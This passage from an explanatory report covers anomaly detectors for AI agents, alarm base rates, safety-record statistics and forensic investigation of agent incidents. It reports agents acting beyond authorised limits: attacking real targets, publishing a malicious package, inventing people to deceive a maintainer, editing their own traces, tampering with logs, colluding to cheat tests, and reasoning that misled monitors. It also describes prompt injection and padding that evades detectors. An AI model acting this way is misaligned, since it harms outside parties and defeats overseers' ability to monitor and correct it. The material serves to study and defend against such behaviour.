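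The training data had to show where each error began. The researchers took successful runs, planted an error in one step, and had a language model continue as if the error were real. This gave them 63,484 trajectories, half normal and half faulty. The faults include wrong actions, pointless loops, and carrying on when the task is finished or impossible. Human reviewers checked 500 trajectories and agreed with the marked error location in 94.5% of them.

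TrajAD reached a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for normal and faulty trajectories) of 81.8%, compared with 70.4% for the same model without the extra training. TrajAD identified the exact faulty step 53.8% of the time, while none of the untrained models exceeded 9.1%. A version trained without household robot tasks still detected faults in them well (83.1%), but it found the exact step only 38.3% of the time, compared with 52.5% for a version trained on such tasks.

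In the hijacked run, TrajAD could prevent the harm by flagging the compressed contact list before the agent sends it. Flagging only the sending would be too late, because the agent can't take back a message. The method also needs the agent's written reasoning, which some providers hide and which is missing from some logs.

### Learning the normal order from outside

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) uses records from a gateway, a program that all tool calls pass through. These records show each tool's inputs and outputs and the order of the calls. The method doesn't need the agent's prompts or reasoning.

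TraceAegis first sorts the tools into levels. If normal runs sometimes read contacts before compressing a file and sometimes after, those two tools share a level, and the tool that sends messages goes on the level below. It then splits each run into short units, in this example "read contacts, send message" and "compress file, send message", so it doesn't need to have seen every possible complete run. Finally, a large language model writes a rule for each unit from past inputs and outputs, such as "compressed photos go to a saved contact".

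A new run has to pass two checks. The order check compares its units with the known ones, and then the language model applies the rules in the meaning check. The hijacked run would pass the order check because it uses the same tools in the same order. The meaning check could catch it, since both the file and the recipient break the rule. But without access to Ana's request, TraceAegis couldn't distinguish a theft from Ana moving her contacts to a new phone.

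TraceAegis with the model GPT-OSS-120B reached an F1 of 0.95 on a clinic assistant and 0.94 on a purchasing assistant, compared with 0.87 and 0.65 when the same model judged the runs without the learned structure. With the smallest model tested, which has 27 billion weights, TraceAegis reached only 0.81 and 0.74. On the purchasing assistant, TraceAegis with this model caught all 150 runs with an unfamiliar sequence of calls, but only 64 of the 150 runs with a familiar sequence and wrong content. The quality of the meaning check therefore depends on the language model used.

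TraceAegis also caught 132 of 140 abnormal sequences that a technology company's own testers had planted. In one, a hidden instruction in a configuration file made the agent write its report before verifying its findings. The researchers don't say how many normal runs TraceAegis flagged at the company.

### Small detectors and large judges

An alternative is to ask a large language model whether anything in the trajectory is wrong. Advani compared Trajectory Guard with several such judges on the synthetic plans.

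| Detector | F1 | Time per plan | Needs a connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Guard | 0.92 | 32 ms on a GPU, 161 ms on a server's ordinary processor | no |
| Gemini Flash 1.5 | 0.95 | 603 ms | yes |
| GPT-4o Mini | 0.92 | 735 ms | yes |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 0.85 | 557 ms | yes |
| Phi-3-mini, a small language model | 0.81 | 892 ms on a data-centre GPU | no |

By these figures, the small detector is about as accurate as the best judges and much faster. But the judges are old models now, and the test favours a detector trained on the same kind of plans.

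Trained detectors can fail on data from a new source. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, trained five small detectors on one collection of agent runs and tested them on another. None did better than chance, with AUCs between 0.47 and 0.52. AlignmentCheck, a ready-made prompt that has a language model check whether each action serves the user's request, reached 0.93 without training on either collection. They didn't test the three designs described here, but Trajectory Guard and TrajAD also learn from labelled or synthetic collections and could fail in the same way.

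Judges raise too many false alarms. With an open model, AlignmentCheck flagged 17% of the normal runs in that test, far too many if attacks are rare. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenClawBench*, found something similar in real agent runs with naturally occurring errors. GPT-5.4 flagged 42% of the runs, although only 15% were labelled as faulty, and its F1 was 0.43. A much smaller model trained on such runs reached 0.73.

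The judge performed poorly partly because its prompt did not define what counted as a fault. On 300 human-labelled runs, adding a written guide to the types of fault raised F1 from 0.29 to 0.56 for GPT-5.4 and from 0.30 to 0.70 for MiniMax-M3. It makes sense to try a better prompt before training a special detector.

Some errors are hard for both to detect. If the agent skips the last step and tells Ana it sent the photos, the run looks almost normal. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) cites a study of such false successes in which five judges, each tested with five prompt styles, never scored an AUC above 0.65.

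### Which of them fit on the device?

The papers on the three designs report no tests on edge devices. The closest measurements are in *MobileGrail* (Zhang, Li and Chen, 2026), which presents a guard model that judges each tap an agent makes on a phone's screen before it happens. On a phone chip, a version with 2 billion weights typically took 4.7 seconds per action and 3.67 GiB of memory, while a cloud judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, took 5.1 seconds. The phone version stopped 71% of violations and interrupted 14% of harmless tasks, compared with 96% and 8% for the cloud judge. However, the cloud judge has to receive every screen, including those showing private messages and payments.

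MobileGrail keeps a short running note of what the user has authorised, which proved more useful for judging a run than how the action looked. The researchers built 35 pairs of runs in which the agent takes the same action, once with the user's authority and once without, as in Ana's two runs. The guard judged both runs correctly in 22 pairs with the note and in 7 without it.

The next table estimates where each detector could run, judging by its size.

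| Detector | Phone | Single-board computer | Microcontroller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order check from TraceAegis | yes | yes | yes, for a fixed set of tools |
| Small recurrent network (22,000 weights) | yes | yes | probably |
| Trajectory Guard | yes | probably | no |
| TrajAD | recent phones, slowly | boards with enough memory, slowly | no |
| Meaning check or large judge | over a connection | over a connection | over a connection |

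The order check needs little more than a list of permitted units. A thousand units of five tools each take 5 KB at one byte per tool. The recurrent network, one of the detectors that Abbasi and colleagues trained, takes 22 KB at one byte per weight, which even a small microcontroller can store. Its only inputs are the names of the tools and ten simple figures, such as the number of calls.

Trajectory Guard reads the steps with a language model of about 23 million weights, which is too large for any microcontroller. TrajAD has 4 billion weights, which take up 2 GB even at 4 bits each, and it would probably need seconds per check, as MobileGrail does. A microcontroller inside a door lock could still check the order of the commands it receives.

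### Artificial faults and real updates

Trajectory Guard and TrajAD both used faults written by a language model for training or testing. This is convenient because the right answer is known, but a detector may learn to recognise patterns in the model's writing instead of the faults. Advani acknowledges this risk of circularity.

Abbasi and colleagues found that a detector that only counted words and phrases scored an AUC of 0.999 on the synthetic collection they used for training. One of its best clues was "2026", which appeared in 74% of the normal runs and 5% of the hijacked ones. In the other collection, five fixed phrases identified nearly every attack. Neither clue is related to how a hijacked agent behaves, and the detector's AUC fell to 0.52 when it was moved from one collection to the other.

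An attacker can also exploit such clues. Several detectors had learned to associate short tool responses with hijacked runs. When the researchers added 1,200 characters of padding to the planted instructions, the recurrent network's recall dropped from 68% to zero. They didn't check whether the padded attacks would still fool an agent.

Software updates can cause false alarms even when there is no attacker. An update might rename the phone's compression tool or add a virus scan for each file. Abbasi and colleagues simulated this by hiding tool names from the detectors. With every name hidden, the recurrent network's false positive rate rose from 4.5% to 74%. Training the network with a fifth of the names hidden at random kept the rate at 5–7%, though the network still became worse at ranking hijacked runs above normal ones.

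After an update, TraceAegis would flag new sequences of tool calls until it had learned them. It never removes a sequence it has accepted, so one that the update was meant to abolish would still pass. A device's maker could avoid both problems by running the new software through ordinary tasks before release and shipping a new list of permitted sequences with the update. Letting the device learn the new sequences by itself is riskier, because it would also learn the activity of any intruder already present as normal.

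### The case for fixed rules

Many bad sequences don't need a learned detector at all. For Ana's phone, someone could write this rule:

if a file contains data from the contacts, and Ana did not name the recipient, ask Ana before sending.

The software has to keep a label on data as it passes from one tool to the next, so that the compressed file is still marked as coming from the contacts. With these labels, the rule works however cleverly the attacker words the web page. An auditor can read the rule, and it keeps working after most updates, as long as the new tools pass the labels on.

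In a test reported in *OpenAgentFlow* (2026), fixed checks of an action's scope, content and origin decided 280 of 300 cases correctly, and 99% of the checks took less than half a millisecond. The full system, which can pass unclear cases to a slower check of their meaning, decided 282 correctly. The test suits fixed rules because the written policy covered most of the cases. Most of the remaining errors were on cases designed to be hard, such as disguised secret values and harmless numbers that looked like secrets.

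Rules miss harms that nobody anticipated, but a learned detector may still flag unusual behaviour, so several systems combine the two. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) blocks tool calls that don't fit known legitimate runs and leaves the doubtful ones to a language-model judge. Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes a service in which lightweight detectors pick out suspicious sessions and a reasoning model examines them. The service analyses logs in the cloud without delaying the agent, so it cannot stop a message the agent is about to send, and it cannot help a phone that is offline.

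A phone could apply fixed rules to every call, run a small detector over the sequence, and consult a large judge model only about calls that look suspicious. When the phone is offline, the safest course is to hold any action it can't undo, such as sending a file or unlocking a door, until its owner approves. The small detector must then have a low false alarm rate, or the owner will soon approve every request without reading it.

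## What do accuracy figures and clean records prove about rare failures?

The rarer the harm, the lower a detector's false alarm rate has to be. Suppose the maker of a phone agent runs a detector on 100,000 tasks a day, 10 of which are harmful. The detector has a recall of 0.91 and flags 5% of harmless tasks, roughly in line with Trajectory Guard's results. It catches about 9 of the harmful tasks and raises about 5,000 false alarms. If each alarm takes five minutes to check, the maker needs about 52 full-time reviewers to find those 9 tasks.

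### Bayes' rule for alarms

Bayes' rule gives the chance that an alarm is right. With base rate b, recall r and false positive rate f,

chance that an alarm is right = b × r ÷ (b × r + (1 − b) × f).

For this fleet,

0.0001 × 0.91 ÷ (0.0001 × 0.91 + 0.9999 × 0.05) ≈ 0.0018,

or about 1 alarm in 550. A better recall hardly helps. If the detector caught all ten harmful tasks, 1 alarm in 501 would be right. For half the alarms to be right, false alarms must be as rare as true ones, so

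f = 0.0001 × 0.91 ÷ 0.9999 ≈ 0.000091,

or about 9 in 100,000.

Axelsson (1999) made this argument about office computers in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. He assumed a small network that writes a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records. If a detector flagged every intrusion record and 1 in 100,000 harmless ones, two thirds of its alarms would be right. If it flagged 1 in 1,000 harmless records, only about 2% of its alarms would be right, and he expected the person in charge to stop responding. His inputs were assumptions too, and the base rate is usually the figure an operator knows least about. If the phone fleet had 100 harmful tasks a day instead of 10, 1 alarm in 56 would be right.

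The lack of a flag from the detector is less informative than it seems. Only about 1 in 105,000 unflagged tasks is harmful, but the rate among all tasks is already just 1 in 10,000.

### Getting more out of the alarms

One remedy is to check in stages. A small detector checks every task, and a slower one checks only the tasks the first has flagged. Suppose each later stage flags 90% of the harmful tasks it receives and 2% of the harmless ones.

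| Stage | Harmful tasks flagged | Harmless tasks flagged | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small detector | 9.1 | 5,000 | 1 in 550 |
| Second check | 8.2 | 100 | 1 in 13 |
| Third check | 7.4 | 2 | about 4 in 5 |

These figures hold only if the checks make unrelated mistakes. If all three flag the same harmless tasks, the later stages remove far fewer false alarms. Each stage also misses some harmful tasks.

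The first stage uses the most battery power because it runs on every task. The later stages mainly add delay. MobileGrail, for example, took several seconds per action on a phone chip. If the second check runs on a server, the device has to send the task record to the server. At 1 kbit/s, sending fifty events of 512 bytes each takes almost three and a half minutes, which is far too long to stop a drone from an imminent collision.

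Another remedy is to weigh each alarm by the harm it might prevent. If an open door could cost Ana $10,000, an alarm with a 1 in 550 chance of being right represents an expected loss of about $18, which justifies asking her, whereas an equally uncertain alarm about a light switch does not. However, this approach delays the most important actions, and an attacker can split the harm into steps that each appear to risk little. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies as a compromise between acting on every alarm and ignoring them all. Waiting for a second alarm makes sense when an intruder stays for days, but not when the threat is a single unlocked door.

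Finally, the maker can pool evidence from the whole fleet and look for something the alarms have in common. Suppose a malicious web page caused all ten harmful tasks, and ten other tasks read the same page without harm. Twenty harmless tasks would normally set off one alarm, but these twenty would set off nine or ten. Counting the fleet's alarms would not reveal the problem, because the number of false alarms varies by about 70 from day to day by chance, which hides 9 real ones.

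This requires each phone to report what its agent read. A 32-byte fingerprint for each of 100 daily tasks comes to 3.2 KB, which takes 26 seconds to send at 1 kbit/s. The reports also reveal some of what the owner reads, since fingerprints of public pages are easy to match. The pattern appears only after several phones have done harm, and an unusual but harmless page could produce it too.

### The rule of three

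An operator may prefer to point to a clean record, such as 10,000 missions without a failure. If a drone fails on a share p of its missions, and the missions are independent, the chance of n clean ones in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

ln(1 − p) ≈ −p when p is small, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n.

For 10,000 clean missions, the bound is 3 in 10,000, or one failure in about 3,300 missions. At nearly 6,000 flights a day, Amazon's drones could complete that many missions without a failure in less than two days, and the record would still be compatible with almost two failures a day. The true rate may be much lower, but the record alone isn't enough to establish that.

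By the same rule, a tester would need to run the detector on about 33,000 harmless tasks without a false alarm to show that its false positive rate is below 9 in 100,000.

Medical researchers use the rule of three for side effects that never appeared in a drug trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to first ask how thoroughly the trial's investigators looked for harm. For a drone, the bound depends on how completely the log records failures. If the log captures only half of all failures, a clean log of 10,000 missions puts the upper bound on the failure rate at 6 in 10,000 instead of 3.

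### Hundreds of millions of miles

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the RAND Corporation, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, a self-driving fleet would have to drive

3 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years. Showing that the cars are 20% safer than human drivers would take about 11 billion miles, or 500 years, because the fleet would then have to reveal a small difference between two low rates.

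Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, had made a similar argument about aircraft software. For an observer who starts with no knowledge of a program, they calculated that after T clean hours

chance of another t clean hours = T ÷ (T + t).

After 1,000 hours without failure, the program has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failure, but only a 10% chance of running for another 9,000. Some aircraft systems must have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. To show by testing alone that a system has an even chance of running for a billion hours without failure, engineers would have to test it for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

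A large fleet covers the distance much faster, but a regulator can't use evidence from that fleet to decide whether to allow it. Derek Jones, a software researcher, called one of Kalra and Paddock's estimates "silly" because 100,000 cars, each driven an hour a day, could cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking whether to allow mass use in the first place.

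Waymo's large robotaxi fleet had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver by the end of June 2026, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*. That is almost the distance in Kalra and Paddock's estimate, but the record is not free of deaths. In September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell, and died after another car hit him, as *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* reports. The human death rate includes such deaths regardless of fault. With one death, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles.

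The evidence on injuries is much stronger because injuries are more common. Waymo calculates that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. A study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, found 81% fewer over 50 million miles.

### Evidence from outside the record

Assessors judge a car or a drone on more than its mileage. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, calculate how much earlier evidence, such as design checks, can shorten the road test. If an assessor is already 90% sure that a car is a hundred times safer than a human driver, the odds are 9 to 1. Being 95% sure requires odds of 19 to 1, so the failure-free miles only have to roughly double the odds.

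The researchers then assume the worst case, that a car that missed its target is barely more dangerous than a human driver and therefore hard to detect. That car would still drive 69 million miles without a death 47% of the time, compared with 99% for a car that met the target. A clean record therefore doubles the odds that the car met its target, and 69 million miles are enough instead of 275 million.

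An assessor who was only 10% sure at the start would need 476 million. The saving is therefore justified only to the extent that the initial confidence is, and a manufacturer has an interest in setting that confidence high. Littlewood and Strigini made the same point in 1993 when they argued that someone who tests a system for 1,000 hours and claims it is reliable over a million must already have believed that before testing.

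Simulation can supply far more missions than any real fleet. By 2020 Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles, about 500 times the distance it had driven on roads. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, say that cheap computing has made very long tests possible, but that the doubt then shifts to the test equipment and the program that judges whether each run was correct. A drone could make a billion simulated deliveries and still, in the real world, hit a kind of cable that the simulator doesn't include.

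A third source of evidence is less serious events, which happen more often. Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, suggested counting crashes instead of deaths, since seat belts and airbags would protect people in driverless cars too. About a million crash-free miles would then be enough, by his reading of Kalra and Paddock's graph, though they put the figure at 1.6 million. Thomas (2016) replied that this holds only if the cars meet the same conditions as human drivers, and equally often.

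Near misses are even more common, but an auditor has to know how often they lead to harm. Zhao and colleagues warn against basing safety claims on a drop in the number of times human drivers take over from self-driving cars. The nearest equivalent for a phone agent is an action that a rule blocked, and a log like PunkGo's doesn't record blocked actions.

A less detailed log can also lead a cautious assessor to a more optimistic conclusion. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied a monitor that can either miss a danger or intervene needlessly. Suppose it fails once after a long clean run. If the log records only "one failure", a cautious assessor can regain confidence after enough further successes. But if the log records a needless intervention, the assessor may have to consider that a good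 monitor might fail only by missing dangers. On that assumption the monitor can't be a good one, and no number of later successes restores confidence. To rule out that assumption, the assessor needs evidence that even good monitors sometimes fail in both ways.

### When the missions are no longer alike

All these calculations assume that future missions will resemble past ones, and a software update breaks that assumption. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out that even a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse this can make the program.

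Zhao and colleagues calculate how much of a system's record still counts as evidence after an update. In their example, the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, and the assessor wants the same 95% confidence in the new version.

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | about 19 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |

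The last figure exceeds the 69 million miles that the old version needed because the assessor had strong evidence about the old version's design, but for the new one has only the belief that it is probably no worse. Evidence about the new design would reduce the required distance.

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes that every software version needs some road testing of its own. For devices with frequent updates, this sets a strict limit. If a fleet makes n flights between updates, all of them clean, the bound is 3 ÷ n, and over the next n flights that allows

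n × 3 ÷ n = 3 failures.

If a maker updates the agent every week and restarts the count with each update, the record alone can therefore never rule out an average of three failures a week, however large the fleet. The auditor also needs the version fingerprints in the event records to know which missions to count. An agent that sometimes falls back on a smaller model needs a separate count for each model.

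A safety record also proves less in a new environment. According to Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním*, Waymo's figures come from cities with almost no snow and exclude motorways, so they prove little about driving on a motorway in a blizzard. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, examine a milder case, where an unchanged car moves from winter to summer driving. With 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous, 1,000 clean winter scenarios replaced only about 120 summer ones, and more winter evidence brought less and less benefit.

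Missions can also be too alike to count as separate tests. Suppose a fleet flies 1,000 missions a day for ten days, and a certain wind would bring down every drone. If all missions on a given day face the same wind, 10,000 clean missions amount to only ten tests, and the dangerous wind could still occur on a quarter of all days. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends the conservative method to tests that may depend on each other.

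Recent language models often generate reasoning text saying that they may be in a test, which makes their test results weaker evidence of how they behave in use.

An attacker who adapts makes both kinds of figure less reliable because, unlike wind acting on a drone, an attacker looks for weak points. A phone agent may handle 10,000 emails safely because none contains the one phrase that would make it unlock the door. Once someone finds and shares that phrase, the agent may fail every time it receives an email containing it. The detector's recall can also fall sharply, as it did when Abbasi and colleagues padded their planted instructions.

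## Can the evidence show whether an action was intended?

When a drone or a home robot does harm, the cause may be an outside attack, a fault or the agent's own choice. "Choice" means that the approved model selected the action while working properly and with accurate information. It doesn't imply that the agent has wishes. An investigator has to distinguish the three causes because different people are to blame in each case and a different repair is needed.

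### A drone in a school playground

Suppose a delivery drone flies 60 metres into a no-fly zone over a school, hits a lamp post and falls into the playground. A learned planner chose its route from the drone's position, a map and the battery level. Someone may have transmitted false GPS signals. The navigation module may have got stuck, as one did over Salisbury Plain. Or the planner may have had the correct position and cut through the zone because its training rewarded short flights, as in the case Meyer and Larmanjat imagine.

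The investigators are unusually lucky to have a complete log, a valid attestation report, a trusted copy of the planner and a neighbour's video of the flight.

| Evidence | False GPS signals | Faulty navigation module | Planner's shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour's video | inside the zone | inside the zone | inside the zone |
| Position in the drone's log | outside the zone | outside the zone | inside the zone |
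| Log verification and attestation | pass | pass | pass |
| Planner rerun on the logged inputs | same route | same route | same route |

Only the logged position differs. If it matches the video, the navigation was working and the planner is the likely cause. If it doesn't, the planner made a reasonable choice based on a false position, and nothing in the table distinguishes the attack from the fault.

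Evidence from outside the drone might show whether an attack or a defect caused the position error. False signals often affect other receivers nearby, so a second drone with the same error would point to an attack. A bench test of the positioning module could reveal a defect. A record of signal strength would also help, because a signal from a transmitter on the ground may be stronger than one from a satellite. But a drone short of storage may keep only the computed position, and the crash may have destroyed the module.

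If the planner is the likely cause, the investigators can change its inputs to see what its choice depended on. Suppose they simulate 100 flights in slightly different winds, and the drone enters the zone on 3 flights when the detour adds 50 metres and on 80 when it adds 600. The planner then takes the zone into account but gives more weight to avoiding a long detour. If the drone crossed just as often with the zone deleted from the planner's map, the planner would be ignoring the zone. The investigators can learn something about the planner's training from either result, but neither shows that anyone wanted drones to fly over schools.

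A saboteur who tampered with the training data before the maker approved the planner could have produced the same shortcut. The approved weights would already contain it, so the attestation would pass, the log would be accurate, and every rerun would reproduce the route. An auditor could tell sabotage from a badly chosen reward only by examining the maker's training records.

Language-model agents have a similar problem with text. In the door example, an investigator could delete the delivery email from the agent's input and run the model again. If the agent now leaves the door locked, the email caused the unlocking. But this test doesn't show whether the sender meant to trick the agent, because a burglar might write the same email as a courier with a heavy parcel.

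### Four incidents on servers

No comparable investigation of an agent on an edge device exists yet. The agents in the following incidents all ran on servers, which mostly kept better records than a drone or phone would.

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran agents through a hacking exercise 122 times, using seven models. It had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to persuade the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

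No outside attacker directed these agents, and configuration errors explain only part of what they did. In a number of runs, AISI had misconfigured the task, which led the agent to conclude wrongly that it could succeed only by going beyond the exercise. But in some other runs, agents went beyond the exercise even though they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended.

AISI could not establish when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes reasoning in which the agent judged that GitHub, the site hosting the project, was "genuinely real". Yet the agent apparently concluded that the project's developers were part of the test. It also edited its earlier public activity to make it look harmless. Mondaq, a legal news site, therefore advises organisations to consider whether agents need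 write access to systems that may later serve as evidence. The same advice applies to an agent on a phone that can open its own log.

#### Hugging Face

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. The disclosure attributed a break-in earlier that month to an autonomous agent system. On 20 July, OpenAI connected the break-in to its own agents, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The agents had escaped from the isolated environment where OpenAI was testing them. A criminal's agent could have sent the same commands, so Hugging Face's logs alone couldn't show that the intruder came from a test.

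*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's later reconstruction of about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. The investigators pieced these together from their own platform's records and the part of the agent's logs that they could retrieve from an outside machine it had used. They also had to decode encrypted commands, most of which they managed to read. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, reposted by skybrian, explains that most actions led nowhere and that the failed attempts hid the successful ones. Rebuilding the sequence by hand was impractical, so the company used AI for that too.

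The agent averaged about 163 recovered actions an hour. A microcontroller with room for 128 events would have kept only the last 47 minutes.

Hugging Face believes that the agent wanted to steal the answers to its test. One of its investigators told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, later studied the agents' own transcripts and messages and found a larger scheme. According to Greenblatt (2026), about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board to help each other cheat, and about 700 of them joined the attack, an offshoot of that effort. The agents also tried to tamper with logs. A victim could not have discovered all of this from its own records and fragments of the attacker's records.

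#### Services Australia

On 18 June, another OpenAI model got into non-public parts of a Medicare statistics service run by Services Australia, a government agency. Its task was to research public spending on medicines for skin conditions. It ran commands, retrieved internal files and wrote files of its own, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). OpenAI discovered this in mid-August and notified the agency on 10 September through a general email address.

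Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its models "took actions we did not intend". This is plausible because the task called for published statistics, but the statement describes the company's intention and doesn't explain why the model went around the restrictions. The Australian government had not detected the access itself, so it first learned of the incident from the company responsible for the model.

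Twelve weeks passed between the access and the notification. Mondaq suggests that companies choose one important task and check which of its records would still exist after 90 days. Few small devices would keep records that long, and an owner who doesn't know anything has happened has no reason to save the log.

#### The keyboard sale

In September a tech reviewer, Matt Robb, was selling a keyboard using Meta's agent Muse. The agent accepted an offer of $600 and gave the buyer his pickup address, Mint reports. Robb had set a permission to "Always" but thought Muse would still ask him about offers. Meta replied that the agent had not breached any privacy controls, and promised to make the permission prompt clearer. The screen also showed the price incorrectly.

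The two sides agree on what the agent did and which setting was on, but they disagree about what the setting covered. A better log of the sale would not settle that. A record of the exact prompt Robb saw when he chose "Always" would help, and the human approval field in *Agent Flight Recorder* is for keeping such a record.

### Changing the evidence and running the agent again

Anthropic made the most thorough attempt to work out why agents acted as they did, studying four incidents in which its own models broke into outside systems during hacking exercises. The models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

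In the most serious case, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public site that most Python software comes from, and fifteen outside machines installed it. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. The break-in looks like an accident if that was an honest mistake, but fresh copies of the model judged 79% of the tool outputs to come from real systems when Anthropic showed them the outputs one at a time. During the incident, the model had clearly identified such signs as real in only about 1% of its steps.

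The investigators then edited the record, restarted the model partway through and measured whether it did the same thing again.

| Change to the record | What the model did |
|---|---|
| Clues that the internet was real, added as it was about to commit to the plan | wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of reruns instead of 11%, but acted outside the exercise just as often (about 45%) |
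| A line stating outright that the host was on the public internet | never uploaded the package by the original route, though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do so |
| A reminder of which systems were in scope, as the latest message | stopped at once in 90% of reruns |
| The same reminder, three turns earlier | stopped in 40% of reruns |

Anthropic calls this behaviour reckless, meaning that the model was willing to do harm in the narrow pursuit of its task. An honest mistake fits the results poorly, because strong clues changed what the model wrote but not what it did. Deliberate harm also fits poorly, because a plain statement of the facts ended the original plan.

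Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target. When the investigators added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Two models can therefore do similar damage for different reasons, and edited reruns can help to tell those reasons apart.

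Reruns can also show that a single run is misleading. In one run, a third model stopped its attack as soon as it identified the target as real, but it carried on in most of the reruns.

The method is uncertain, partly because an edited record can't perfectly reproduce the original situation and a model restarted after a series of harmful steps may continue simply because of those steps. Anthropic also used language models to classify most of the results. Because the company was investigating its own product, it has given METR access to transcripts and staff for an independent investigation.

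Few edge devices could support such an investigation, which requires the model's weights, every tool output the agent read and enough computing power for many reruns. A phone owner with only a log of actions can't do it, and if the model belongs to a cloud provider, the provider has to cooperate.

### Written reasoning as evidence

In its first report, in July, Anthropic said the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. The company now regrets making such strong claims about a model's beliefs based on what it had written. Later questioning of Mythos 5 shows why. When asked whether its actions might do real harm, it acknowledged the possibility in 13% of cases, but in 27% when the investigators described the answer as a private note that operators would not read. When pressed on why it was continuing despite the risk, it often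 withdrew the admission.

A model's reasoning can also leave out what the model did. If developers penalise a model for mentioning shortcuts in its reasoning, it may learn to take them without mentioning them.

A model's written reasoning can mislead automated monitors as well as people. Anthropic tested new monitors that check this reasoning for reckless behaviour and found that they would have missed the PyPI incident, because the model's text led them to treat the environment as simulated.

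Still, the agent's reasoning is worth keeping where there is room. AISI learned from it that the agent had considered whether GitHub was real, which no list of actions could have shown. An auditor can use the reasoning to decide which reruns to try, but should give it weight only where the agent's actions change as one would expect from it.

### Finding the agent and the step

An investigator has to know which agent acted before asking why it did so. This is difficult when several agents work on one task. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced a test called Who&When, with failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. For each failure, human reviewers marked the responsible agent and the decisive step, meaning the earliest one whose correction would have led to success. The best method for identifying the agent used a language model to read the log and was right 53.5%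 of the time. The best accuracy for identifying the step was 14.2%.

Newer detectors do better, but on easier material. TrajAD found the faulty step just over half the time in tests where most of the errors had been planted in the work of single agents. An investigator who relied on it would still blame the wrong step almost half the time.

Both tests assume a single decisive error. When 700 agents attacked one company and shared their methods, correcting any one of them might have changed nothing. Logs may also point to the wrong agent. In AISI's exercise, one agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub that later agents found and used, so a record of the account would not have shown which agent was using it. Infosecurity Magazine recommends giving each agent its own identity and a named owner. In a home, this means the vacuum cleaner, the lock and the phone's assistant should not all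 use the owner's login.

### Control incidents

On 16 October 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published voluntary practices that treat some of these events as a separate category, called control incidents. According to the summary in Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, a control incident is a significant action by a highly capable agent that breaches the limits on its task or on human oversight, without direction from an operator or an adversary. The practices are aimed mainly at companies that train and test advanced agents, so a delivery drone would probably fall outside them.

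Under the definition, the investigator doesn't have to prove what the agent wanted, but still has to rule out an adversary, which means showing that nothing in the agent's input was a planted instruction. That takes a complete record of what the agent read, which a device can't provide if it has overwritten the relevant email.

It may also be unclear who counts as an adversary. One of AISI's agents planted hidden instructions for other people's coding assistants. If an assistant had obeyed them, its owner would have been attacked by an agent that nobody had told to attack.

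The recommended practices are to notify the people affected, preserve evidence and check containment before work resumes. Eurasia Review's article adds that an incident report should separate what investigators observed from what they suppose the agent intended. For the drone, "entered the zone at 14:02:10" would go in one field, and "the planner preferred the shorter route" in another, with the simulated flights that support it.

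### Asking whether the action was authorised

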